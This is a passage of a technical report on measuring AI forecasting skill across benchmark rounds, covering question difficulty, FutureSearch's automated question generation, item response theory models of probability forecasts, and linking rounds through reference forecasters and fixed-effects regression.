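Changes in volatility can make a question template harder or easier even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a monthly question asks whether a share index will move by more than 5%. If monthly changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the probability is about 5%, and a forecaster who gives that probability has an expected Brier score of 0.04. In a turbulent month with a standard deviation of 5%, the probability rises to 32% and the expected score to 0.22. Turbulence would hardly affect a question on whether the index will rise at all, because the probability would stay near 50% in both months. A crisis can also decide many questions at once, making the round's average score depend heavily on a single event.

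The people or programs that write the questions also affect difficulty, because small changes in wording change the odds. A question on whether measles cases will pass 2,000 is hard if forecasters expect about 2,000 and easy if they expect 3,000. Organisers can also change how they choose among finished questions. For the Pros' tournament in early 2025, Metaculus staff picked questions by hand to cover varied themes and avoid related outcomes. From the next quarter, they drew them at random from the bots' questions, subject to some scheduling limits. Random selection is easier to repeat, but the switch may have changed the difficulty.

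### Separating the mix from changes within a family

A round's average can change because it has more questions from an easy family, or because the questions within a family have changed. To separate the two, let w be a family's share of the questions and m a forecaster's average score in that family, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the two rounds. The round's average is the sum of w × m over all families, and the difference between the two averages is

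Σ (w₂ − w₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2 + Σ (m₂ − m₁) × (w₁ + w₂)/2.

The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the change within families. They add up exactly to the total difference.

Suppose half the questions in the first round are dataset questions, on which a model scores 0.10, and half are market questions, on which it scores 0.20, so its average is 0.15. In the second round it does worse on both kinds, scoring 0.12 and 0.22, but 80% of the questions are now dataset questions. Its average falls to 0.14, which looks like an improvement. The formula gives −0.03 for the change in mix and +0.02 for the change within families, for a total of −0.01.

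The same calculation works for Metaculus's head-to-head scores, where higher is better, with the three question formats as families. From the first to the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average over the questions with format scores fell by about 3.2 points. The change in the mix of formats raised the average by 1.8 points, mainly because there were fewer multiple-choice questions, while changes within formats lowered it by 5.0. By spring 2026 the bots had gained about 19 points on the Pros. Based on Metaculus's scores by format, the mix contributed only about one point of that gain, so a shift toward easier formats does not explain why the bots nearly caught up.

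The result depends on how finely we divide the questions. A shift from football to chess counts as a change within a family if "sport" is one family, but as a change in the mix if each sport has its own. The formula also needs scores from both rounds, so it can't handle a new format until the second time that format appears. And a change within a family may come from the forecaster instead of the questions.

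### Controlling difficulty when choosing questions

The simplest control is a written content plan, which exam designers call a blueprint. It sets how many questions each round will have from each topic, source, format and horizon. For market questions, it can also set quotas by price range, using prices from a fixed date before forecasts are due. It can't set a quota for Yes outcomes, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

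This only works if the quotas stay fixed. In spring 2026, the mix of formats in Metaculus's tournament roughly matched the mix on its website. Over the previous year, the share of numeric questions had risen from 21% to 31%, and the share of multiple choice had fallen from 21% to 13%. Matching the site keeps the tournament representative of it, but the tournament's mix then changes whenever the site's does. Organisers who miss their quotas can correct the average afterwards by giving each family a fixed weight. In the example above, equal weights would give 0.15 for the first round and 0.17 for the second, which correctly shows that the model did worse.

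Within each quota, organisers can draw questions at random from a defined pool to keep personal taste from affecting the choice. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to draw an equal number of questions from each of its nine original sources, spread evenly across topics. A random draw from the whole pool would have taken half the questions from the database of political violence. But a quota is useful only if the source has enough questions to fill it. One of the original forecasting sites had 18 questions in the pool, while an equal share of 500 questions would be about 55.

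Question families built from time series don't run out in this way. One ForecastBench template, for instance, produces questions about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise at least 10% above this month's value by a given date. Software can generate this question for any country in the database, every month and at the same fixed horizons. The wording stays the same, but a 10% rise is more likely in a country where the count varies more. A better template could base the threshold on how much the series has varied recently. In the share-index example, a threshold of one standard deviation gives a probability of about 32% in both calm and turbulent months. This would still fail at the start of a crisis, when recent variation is a bad guide to what comes next.

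Organisers can also screen questions by predicted difficulty, for example by asking a model for forecasts and dropping the questions that seem too easy based on its answers, but this can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each give one outcome 95% on half of the questions, are right 95% of the time on those, and answer 50% on the rest. If the questions on which one model is confident are unrelated to those on which the other is, each has an expected Brier score of about 0.15 on the full set. If the organisers keep only the questions on which the first model answered 50%, its expected score rises to 0.25 while the second model's stays at 0.15, so the first looks much worse even though the two are equally good. Screening also removes any question on which the first model was confidently wrong, so a tendency to overconfidence may go unnoticed.

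Replacing the screening model with a better one makes the remaining questions harder, because the better model is rightly certain about more questions and the screen removes them. Forecasters could then improve for years while their average score stayed the same. It is safer to use the predictions of several models to fill fixed quotas of easy, medium and hard questions, and to leave those models off the leaderboard.

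### FutureSearch's automated system

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe how FutureSearch automated the supply of one-off questions. The system started with 2,000 recent news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. An LLM agent with web search read each text and generated up to seven rough questions, 14,073 in total. A second agent then gave every question precise definitions, dates and a source for the answer.

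Both agents had instructions about difficulty. A reasonable forecast had to lie between 5% and 95%, and the second agent was to aim for between 30% and 70%, moving numerical thresholds to wherever the outcome was most uncertain. The questions then went through four checks by separate agents:

- The first rated whether research and good judgement would lead to a better forecast.
- The second rated whether the wording was clear enough to settle the outcome.
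- The third judged whether an AI agent would be able to resolve the question.
- The fourth made a forecast, to identify trivial questions.

A question had to get the top rating on each of the first three checks. The researchers had planned to drop questions with a forecast below 2% or above 98%, but they kept them because there were so few. The first check still did some screening by predicted difficulty, since it also covered whether the answer was almost certain. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

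The agents wrote the questions in about a week in autumn 2025, and the questions resolved by the end of December. In January 2026, three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent rechecked the 131 questions on which they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors, which gives an estimated accuracy of 95% (the 95% interval for the error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%). Two of the errors reversed the outcome, and in the other two the system should have annulled the question. If 2% of outcomes are reversed, the Brier score of a forecaster who gives the true outcome a 75% probability on average worsens by about 0.01. A more accurate resolver in the next round would therefore make the questions look slightly easier.

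To validate the questions, Bosse and colleagues tested whether stronger models scored better on them. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149, GPT-5 Mini 0.155, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.165 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Since 29% of the questions resolved Yes, forecasting 29% for every question would have scored about 0.206. Gemini 3 Pro's score equals this 0.206 plus a calibration error of 0.013, minus a refinement of 0.085. Its result is less reliable than the others because the model came out near the end of 2025, when some of the outcomes were probably already public, and made its forecasts from research that GPT-5 had gathered in October. Its test therefore resembles a backtest, although the model could not search the web.

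More effort also seemed to help. On 500 of the questions, chosen at random, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when it also received forecasts on three to five smaller questions. But the research for the smaller questions took place two days later, which may explain some of the gain.

These tests show that the questions separate strong models from weak ones, but not that a second run of the system would produce equally difficult questions. One reason to doubt that it would is that the news at the time determined many of the topics, with 121 questions about diplomacy over the war in Gaza and 61 about Iran's nuclear programme. A later run with a better model might also set thresholds closer to even odds. The checks also left in some easy questions, and outside experts who reviewed a sample of the final set judged about 17% of it trivial or uninteresting. Questions on whether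 a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, so the share of such questions would affect a new batch's difficulty. A larger supply of questions does not by itself make batches comparable, although FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* presents the system as a step towards an "infinitely scalable" benchmark.

### Template questions and one-off questions

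Template questions are easier to keep stable, because organisers can repeat them under the same rules and look up how earlier ones resolved. But developers can study the same records. Good Judgment argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters answered ForecastBench's dataset questions in 2024 without knowing their form or sources beforehand, whereas AI developers now know both. Good Judgment sells forecasting services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is reasonable. Bosse and colleagues add that questions from recurring data tend to be trivial or to have closely related outcomes.

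Simulated worlds such as the Freeciv games offer even more control. Researchers could replay the same starting position many times to estimate an event's true probability, which they can't do with real events. But simulated questions are less relevant to real-world forecasting. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between Brier scores in the simulation and on ForecastBench's dataset questions was only 0.43.

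One-off questions cover a wider range of events and are closer to the forecasts people need for decisions, but their difficulty is hard to match from round to round, even with quotas for topic, horizon and market price. Two markets can both be priced at 50% even though one depends on a coin toss and the other on a court case that a careful reader of the filings could predict.

A benchmark therefore needs both templated and one-off questions, in fixed proportions and with separate scores. The templated questions give a steadier measure of change over time, and the one-off questions help check whether progress on the templated ones carries over to unfamiliar events.

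## How does item response theory place forecasters and questions on one scale?

Fixed quotas can't guarantee that two rounds are equally hard, so organisers also need to estimate from the forecasts how hard the questions were. Item response theory is one way to do this, and most large international comparisons of school pupils, such as PISA, rely on it (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Item Response Theory*).

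### Right and wrong answers

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% if two units above and 95% if three. Equivalently, ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, so each extra unit of difficulty lowers the log-odds by one.

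Suppose two items have difficulties of 0 and 1. Pupils with an ability of 3 get the first right 95% of the time and the second 88% of the time, a gap of 7 percentage points. For pupils with an ability of 0, the figures are 50% and 27%, a gap of 23 points. The percentage gap depends on the pupils' ability, but the log-odds of a correct answer are exactly 1 lower on the second item for both groups. A researcher could therefore test either group and find the same difference in difficulty.

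Because item response theory puts ability and difficulty on one scale, it can compare people who took different tests. Someone who gets 73% right on items with a difficulty of 0 has an estimated ability of about 1. Someone who gets 50% right on items with a difficulty of 1.5 has a higher estimated ability, 1.5, despite the lower raw score.

Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a program searches for the values that make all the responses together most probable. It calculates this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the individual responses, which is valid only if responses are independent once we know a test-taker's ability. Statisticians call this assumption local independence. Forecasting questions can violate it, because one war or election can decide many of them at once.

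The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Two items with a difficulty of 0 might have discriminations of 2 and 0.5. Test-takers with abilities of 1 and −1 would get the first item right 88% and 12% of the time, but the second 62% and 38% of the time. A correct answer to the first item is therefore much better evidence of ability, and it gets four times as much weight in the ability estimate.

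### A scale with no natural zero or unit

The Rasch formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. In the two-parameter model, the unit is arbitrary too. Doubling every ability θ and difficulty b while halving every discrimination a leaves a(θ − b) the same, as *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) shows. The scale can also be reversed, with lower numbers for more able forecasters, unless researchers require the discriminations to be positive.

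Researchers set the scale's zero and unit by convention. *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* (2022) sets the zero of the Rasch scale by making the difficulties add up to zero. For the two-parameter model, researchers usually give the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an ability of 1 is one standard deviation above the group's average.

In a benchmark with many rounds, setting the average ability to 0 in each round can hide progress. If every forecaster improves by half a unit between two rounds, the second round's average is still 0, and the questions appear to have become half a unit easier. To see the improvement, the organisers have to fix the scale's zero and unit once and keep them for later rounds.

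### Why forecasts need other models

Scoring a forecast as right or wrong by whether it gave more than 50% to what happened would treat 51% and 99% the same. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) keeps that difference for multiple-choice exams by fitting the two-parameter curve directly to the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. The curve approaches 100% as ability rises. This suits an exam, where a sufficiently able test-taker would know the answer, but not a coin toss, for which the best possible forecast is 50%.

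All the forecasters also share a single random outcome on each question. Suppose strong forecasters correctly give an event a 90% chance, while weak ones say 50%. One time in ten the event doesn't happen, and the strong forecasters get a Brier score of 0.81, much worse than the weak ones' 0.25. The question then looks very hard, and it seems to favour the weaker forecasters.

Testing more pupils gives a better estimate of an exam item's difficulty, but adding forecasters does not remove the effect of a surprising outcome, because they are all scored against the same outcome. The estimated difficulty of a single forecasting question therefore always combines how hard it was to forecast with how surprising the outcome was.

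### A model of reported probabilities

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues proposed an early solution in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (2016). They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Between September 2011 and April 2013, 1,593 people made forecasts on 199 questions for the project. The researchers kept data from 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 two-answer questions.

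The model starts with the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It converts this to a position on the bell curve (the probit conversion), so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes 2 and 16% becomes −1. For a forecast made t days before the question closes, the converted value is

y = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−ct) + λθ + error.

Here b₁ is how easy the question is at the moment it resolves, b₀ is how easy it is long before, and c sets how quickly it moves from one to the other. The last two terms are the effect of the forecaster's ability, θ, and a random error. The coefficient λ sets how much ability matters on a question. Each question has its own b₀, b₁ and λ, while c is the same for all. Dividing λ by the standard deviation of the question's error gives the question's discrimination. The abilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

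Suppose a question has b₁ = 1.5, b₀ = 0, c = 0.02 and λ = 0.5. A typical forecast from someone of average ability assigns the eventual outcome a probability of 62% at 80 days and 89% at 10 days. For someone one standard deviation above average, the probabilities are 79% and 96%. A forecast of 79% at 80 days is therefore better evidence of ability than one of 89% at 10 days, even though its Brier score is worse.

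To test the model, Merkle and colleagues hid 30% of the forecasts and predicted them from the rest. The model explained 43% of the variation in the hidden forecasts. A model based only on the question explained about 15%, and one based only on the forecaster about 5%, so even among human forecasters, the question mattered more than the forecaster. All but one of the questions became easier as they approached resolution.

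The researchers also tested how well ten forecasts from a person could reveal ability. Over 20 random splits of the data, the ability estimated from ten forecasts had an average correlation of 0.73 with the ability estimated from later ones. The correlation was 0.48 for plain Brier scores and 0.59 for Brier scores standardised within each question. Because each measure was compared only with itself, these correlations show how consistent it is, not how well it captures forecasting ability.

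There is reason to worry about that here, because the measure is not proper. A forecaster's estimated ability rises in a straight line with y. Write z(q) for the converted value of a forecast q, so that z(1 − q) = −z(q). If an event has a true probability p and the question carries the same weight whichever way it resolves, a forecaster who says q can expect a y of

p × z(q) + (1 − p) × z(1 − q) = (2p − 1) × z(q).

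When p is above 0.5, the expected score keeps growing as q approaches 100%. If the true probability is 70%, an honest forecaster who reports 70% expects a score of 0.21, while one who reports 99% expects 0.93.

Merkle and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and in their data the person with the highest estimated ability often made extreme forecasts. The ability estimates had a rank correlation of −0.84 with forecasters' median Brier scores but only −0.43 with their mean scores, because the model gives little weight to occasional very bad forecasts. Participants had no reason to exaggerate, since the project had told them it would judge them by their Brier scores, but AI developers would have one if a leaderboard used the ability estimates.

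### Building the Brier score into the model

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, took the score that forecasters were trying to improve and built their model around it. They rounded each forecast to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, which leaves six possible Brier scores on a yes/no question. If s is one of these scores, the probability that a forecaster gets it is proportional to

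e^(a(1 − s)(θ − b − ρ)).

Dividing by the sum of this expression over all six scores makes the probabilities add up to 1. The question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, as in the two-parameter model. The extra term ρ varies by score but not by question, to account for people using some answers more than others. As ability rises, a perfect score becomes more likely relative to every other score.

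In this model, the estimate of a forecaster's ability θ depends on their answers only through a weighted sum of their Brier scores. We get the probability of all their answers together by multiplying the expressions for the separate questions, which adds the exponents. The part that contains both θ and the scores is θ × Σ a(1 − s), so the scores affect the estimate only through Σ as.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same two questions, which have discriminations of 3 and 0.3. The first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.04 on the more discriminating question and 0.64 on the other, and the second gets the reverse. Both average 0.34. Weighting each score by its question's discrimination gives sums of 0.31 for the first forecaster and 1.93 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster gets a much higher ability estimate.

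Bo and colleagues fitted the model to 157 yes/no questions answered by the same 241 forecasters, 91 of whom were superforecasters. The model separated the superforecasters from the rest more clearly than the Brier score did. The two groups' average abilities were 2.09 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.55 for their average Brier scores. The project had chosen the superforecasters by their Brier scores, so some separation was inevitable on either measure.

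A better test used 130 people who also forecast in the project's fourth year. Ability estimates from the first three years explained 39% of the variation in their fourth-year Brier scores, compared with 37% for their earlier Brier scores and 7% for ability estimates from the model of Merkle and colleagues. A measure built on the Brier score has an advantage in predicting Brier scores, but the gap between the two models still suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. The gain over plain Brier scores was small, perhaps because these unusually active forecasters had answered mostly the same questions. Adjusting for difficulty should help more when forecasters answer different ones.

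The researchers then fitted the model to a larger set of 393 forecasters and 244 questions, with no forecast for about 40% of the possible forecaster-question pairs. For the 205 people in both sets, the two ability estimates correlated at 0.92. For the questions in both sets, the correlation was 0.93 for difficulty but only 0.70 for discrimination. Because the two sets shared many of the same forecasts, these figures show how stable the estimates are when the sample grows, but don't test whether they would be stable in a new round.

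Bo and colleagues present their approach as a way to bring proper scoring into IRT, but the ability estimate is proper only if a question's weight doesn't depend on how it resolves. Their own results suggest that a surprising outcome tends to reduce a question's weight. The model fitted 22 of the 157 questions poorly, and these had an average discrimination of 0.3, compared with 2.29 for all the questions. The 22 included 13 of the 32 questions whose outcome broke with the status quo, but only 7 of the 120 whose outcome preserved it.

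Weights that depend on the outcome can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the question gets a weight of 2 if the event happens and 0.5 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says q expects a weighted score of 0.7 × 2 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × 0.5 × q². This is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 1.4 / 1.55, so the forecaster should expect a better score from saying about 90% than from saying 70%. Organisers could avoid this by setting the weights in advance, for example from the discrimination of earlier questions in the same family.

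The model also doesn't account for when a forecast was made. It gives each question a single difficulty, averaged over all the dates on which people answered it, which was a weakness in a tournament where people could forecast whenever they liked. Each ForecastBench round has a common due date, so organisers could treat each combination of question and forecast date as a separate item.

### Numerical forecasts

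In both of these models, forecasts become more extreme as ability rises. The ideal forecaster gives 100% to whatever happens, which would require clairvoyance. A model for the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which measures people's forecasting skill, has a different ideal. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues presented this model in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* at a conference in July 2025.

The test asks about quantities instead of events. One question was how much US food prices would rise over the 12 months to May 2024. Participants give five numbers in increasing order, which mark out how likely they think different values are. The middle number is one that they think the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Since some questions are about percentages and others about dollars, the researchers put all errors on a common footing:

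Y = (forecast − outcome) / historical standard deviation of the series.

If inflation has had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a forecast of 3% when the outcome is 2% gives an error of 0.5 standard deviations.

The model assumes that these errors follow a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with thicker tails than the normal one. The thicker tails keep a few wild answers from dominating the results. For the q-th of a person's five numbers, the centre and spread of the distribution are

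centre = b + Q_q × d,

spread = σ / e^(aθ).

In the formula for the centre, b shifts all five numbers up or down together, d sets the typical distance between them, and the Q_q are constants that keep them in order. Ability affects only the spread. The question's difficulty is σ, the spread for someone of average ability, and its discrimination is a. With a = 0.5, the spread is σ/1.65 for someone with an ability of 1 and 1.65σ for someone with an ability of −1.

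This model treats bad luck differently. If a sudden shock moves food prices after everyone has answered, all the forecasts miss in the same direction, but b absorbs the shared error and nobody's ability estimate falls much. However, the centre of the distribution comes from the forecasts, so ability in this model means closeness to what good forecasters typically said. Setti and colleagues note that a person's ability estimate is highest when their forecasts exactly match the model's expected forecasts. Suppose nearly everyone forecasts inflation of 2%, one person forecasts 4%, and 4% is correct. The model counts the 4% forecast as a large error, which is reasonable if the person was lucky but penalises them if they knew something the others had missed.

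The researchers fitted the model to forecasts by 1,194 people on 32 items, divided among six versions of the test. They set the scale by assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ability estimates were less uncertain than average S-scores, a proper score for forecasts of this kind, and the questions' parameters were reasonably stable over a month. Part of the extra certainty may be artificial. The model treats the five numbers in a person's forecast as independent evidence, but if the middle number is too high, the other four probably are too.

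This is hard to check because the results come from conference slides, and Setti's CV (2025) still listed no full paper on the model in late December. The slides plot how well the abilities predict later accuracy but give no figures in the text.

The model can't take yes/no forecasts, so ForecastBench could not use it without adding a new kind of question, though that might be worth doing. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), Zhu, Budescu and colleagues had 1,147 people answer 36 questions twice, once by giving five numbers and once by giving probabilities for five ranges. The five-number format needed fewer questions to measure skill reliably, although more people seemed confused by it.

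### Which questions separate strong forecasters?

Item information measures how precisely a response to an item lets us estimate a test-taker's ability, θ. It is the second derivative of the response's log probability with respect to θ, with the sign reversed, averaged over the possible responses. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, use item information to choose which cognitive tests to give a person next, based on the results so far.

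In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. Information is highest when ability equals difficulty, and doubling the discrimination quadruples that peak. With a discrimination of 1, an item of difficulty 0 gives 0.25 units of information about a person with an ability of 0, but only 0.045 about a person with an ability of 3, who has about a 95% chance of getting it right. A hundred such items would measure the first person's ability with a standard error of 0.2 and the second person's with a standard error of 0.47. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues found a similar pattern in their battery of reasoning and numeracy tests, which generally gave more information about weaker people than stronger ones.

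Using harder questions often fails to separate strong forecasters, although it works for students in a school exam. Under the model of Bo and colleagues, a question's information about people of a given ability is a² times the variance of the Brier scores they would get on it. A coin toss therefore gives no information about competent forecasters, and the question about Summer McIntosh's swimming record gives almost none about strong ones. A court case that a careful reader of the filings could predict is more useful, because even good forecasters will differ on it and the differences depend on skill.

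In data from the Good Judgment Project, questions with poor average Brier scores tended to have low discrimination, whereas difficulty itself correlated only weakly with discrimination (0.17). Many questions on which everyone did badly had surprising outcomes. Merkle and colleagues also had two experts rate how surprising each outcome was, and questions with more surprising outcomes tended to have lower discrimination, though the correlation was modest (−0.26). An organiser who selected the questions with the worst scores to challenge the best models would mostly get questions on which forecasters were unlucky.

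Setti and colleagues do report that harder questions measure skilled forecasters better, but this result seems to depend on how they calculated it. In their model, ability changes only the spread of the errors. If errors can take any value, the expected information from each of the five numbers is

a² × 2ν / (ν + 3),

where ν is the "degrees of freedom" of the Student t distribution, which is smaller when the tails are thicker. Neither ability nor difficulty appears in this formula, so a question is equally informative about everyone. The researchers counted only errors between −10 and 10, and any advantage for harder questions must come from that limit. The formula does show that a question is more informative when its discrimination is high and wild errors are rare.

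Before a one-off forecasting question resolves, nobody can estimate how much information it will provide about forecasters' skill. At best, organisers can look at earlier questions from the same family and drop families that have never separated good forecasters from bad ones.

### Is forecasting ability one thing?

All three models describe a forecaster with a single number, though someone may be good at forecasting share prices and bad at forecasting elections. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues make the same assumption for cognitive tests and call it "surely incorrect". They use it anyway because they want the single number that best predicts accuracy, and because estimating more abilities makes each estimate noisier.

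Several results suggest that people have a general forecasting ability. Bo and colleagues' ability estimates predicted accuracy on new questions a year later. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.67 between skill on cognitive tests and accuracy on 36 forecasting questions, although the tests were unrelated to the questions' topics. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024), reports that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy across many kinds of events, which would not be possible if skill at forecasting finance were largely unrelated to skill at forecasting politics.

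Evidence on experts supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, in a tournament about existential risks. But an average over all topics could hide an advantage for specialists in their own fields. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. These shared mistakes would make the questions look hard in an IRT model but would not help distinguish between forecasters.

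None of this is a direct test, because the studies behind the three models do not compare a single ability with several. Their data are also not ideal for that comparison. The Good Judgment Project asked mainly about geopolitics, so a forecaster weak in science or finance would hardly have shown it. Bo and colleagues checked whether the 22 poorly fitting questions came from particular subjects and saw no obvious pattern. Merkle and colleagues' model left more than half of the variation in forecasts unexplained. Some of that could be specialised skill, although much of it is probably noise.

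How well a single ability describes forecasters also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 1, and skill in a particular subject varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. General ability then accounts for 92% of the variance in skill on that subject. In a select group whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 0.3, it accounts for 50%. The Forecasting Proficiency Test recruited a wide range of people, which makes a single ability look more adequate than it would among superforecasters, or among the leading AI models, whose overall scores are close together.

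Organisers can test the assumption by estimating each forecaster's ability separately for each subject and then correlating the estimates. Measurement error makes abilities look less related than they are, so organisers have to correct for it. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two estimates' reliabilities. An estimate's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't error. If the finance and politics estimates have a correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.6 / √0.56, or about 0.8. A single score would then be a useful summary, but organisers would still need to take the subjects into account.

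If the abilities turn out to be distinct, one model that Chen and colleagues describe replaces aθ with a sum, a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ and so on, so that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Many different sets of abilities then fit the responses equally well. Researchers can resolve this ambiguity by specifying in advance which questions measure which ability, for example by assigning each question to a subject.

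The simpler option is to keep one score and a fixed mix of subjects. Suppose one model has an ability of 1 in finance and −1 in politics, while another has 0 in both. In a round with equal numbers of questions on each subject, they score about the same. If 80% of the next round's questions are about finance, the first model will have an average ability of about 0.6 and appear to have improved. The usual adjustment for difficulty will not remove this error, because it assumes that finance questions are equally hard for two forecasters with the same overall ability.

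## How can rounds with no questions in common be compared?

Item response theory can put forecasters from different rounds on one scale only if something connects the rounds. Otherwise, higher scores in one round could be due to either better forecasters or easier questions, with no way to tell which.

Raw scores can't be compared directly across such rounds, because they depend far more on the questions than on the forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven models' Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Averaging over many questions helps, but slowly. By those figures, even with 170 randomly drawn questions in each round, chance differences between the questions would move a round's average about as much as the models differ from one another (85.2 / 170 ≈ 0.5). The paper warns that seven models are too few to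 measure the model's share well, so 170 is a rough estimate. The problem is worse when forecasters pick their own questions, because their average scores then also reflect which events they chose, as Bo and colleagues point out.

### Linking in school tests

Exam boards have a similar problem when they write a new test every year. They solve it by linking, which means putting results from different tests on one scale. They usually include some of last year's items, called anchor items, in this year's test. The board estimates item difficulties separately for each year, so each anchor item has two estimates. Since the items are the same, the board attributes any systematic difference between the estimates to a difference between the two years' scales.

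The scales can differ in both their zero and their unit, so the board needs two numbers to convert one into the other. The mean-sigma method calculates them from the mean and standard deviation (SD, or sigma) of the anchor items' difficulties:

u = SD(old) / SD(new),

v = mean(old) − u × mean(new).

An ability or difficulty x on the new scale becomes ux + v on the old one, and a discrimination a becomes a/u. If the anchor items have a mean difficulty of 0.5 and an SD of 1 on last year's scale, but a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.8 on this year's, then u is 1.25 and v is 0.5. A pupil with an ability of 1 on this year's scale therefore has an ability of 1.75 on last year's.

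The board can also link two tests through pupils who sit both, using the same formula with the pupils' abilities in place of the item difficulties. This method assumes that the pupils' abilities stay the same between tests, instead of the difficulty of the anchor items. If the pupils had a year of lessons between the two tests, their progress would make the second test look easier than it was.

### What can replace the anchor items

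A forecasting benchmark has no anchor items. Even a question that stays open for several rounds, such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", counts as a different item in each round.

Two rounds with no questions in common can be linked by a forecaster who takes part in both, just as two exams can be linked by a pupil who sits both. This reference forecaster can be an old model that the organisers keep running, a team of people, or a market price. A market price is in effect a forecast by the market's traders, and it is available for every market question in every round.

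The other possible link is a question family, a set of questions written from the same template. The organisers assume that this month's questions from a template are on average as hard as last month's, and attribute the difference in scores to the forecasters. An exam board can do the reverse when two large random samples of pupils take different tests. It assumes that the samples are equally able and attributes the difference in scores to the tests.

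Linking rounds through an old model assumes that the model's skill stays constant, while linking them through a question family assumes that the family's difficulty does. If an old model's Brier score on ForecastBench's riot questions improves from 0.18 to 0.14, the first assumption implies that the questions became 0.04 easier. The second implies that the model became 0.04 better, which is hard to believe because nobody has changed it. Families also can't link one-off questions, so they are more useful as a check than as the only link.

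A reference forecaster who answers both rounds can reverse a comparison between forecasters who each answered only one. Suppose forecaster A has a Brier score of 0.16 in round 1 and forecaster B has 0.13 in round 2, so B's raw score is better by 0.03. The reference forecaster scored 0.18 in round 1 and 0.14 in round 2. If the reference forecaster did equally well both times, round 2 was easier by 0.04. Adding 0.04 to B's score to put it on the scale of round 1 gives 0.17, so A is better by 0.01.

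The expected Brier score for a forecast q and a true probability p, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), shows why this works. The second term is the same for a reference forecaster who says r, so subtracting that forecaster's expected score leaves

(q − p)² − (r − p)².

The comparison now depends only on how far each forecaster was from the true probabilities, so a round full of questions with near-even odds no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage. The link between the two rounds is therefore sound if R's average squared distance from the true probabilities is the same in both. Running the same model under the same conditions does not quite guarantee this, because the second round may cover topics that the model is less accurate on.

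### The two-way fixed-effects model

A real benchmark has hundreds of forecasters and thousands of questions, and most forecasters have answered only some of them. A regression can combine all the comparisons:

s_ij = α_i + γ_j + ε_ij.

Here s_ij is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, α_i is the forecaster's effect (lower is better), γ_j is the question's difficulty (higher is harder), and ε_ij is the part of the score that α_i and γ_j don't explain. Economists call this a two-way fixed-effects model because it has a separate number for every forecaster and every question. It is simpler than item response theory models because it has no discrimination parameters for questions and all its terms are in Brier points.

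A program picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared ε. At the minimum, each γ_j equals the average of s_ij − α_i over the forecasters who answered question j, and each α_i equals the average of s_ij − γ_j over the questions that forecaster i answered. The program can find these values by starting with a guess and alternating between the two averages until the values converge. As in item response theory, the zero point is arbitrary. In the example above, setting R's effect to 0 gives difficulties of 0.18 and 0.14 for the two rounds, and effects of −0.02 for A and −0.01 for B.

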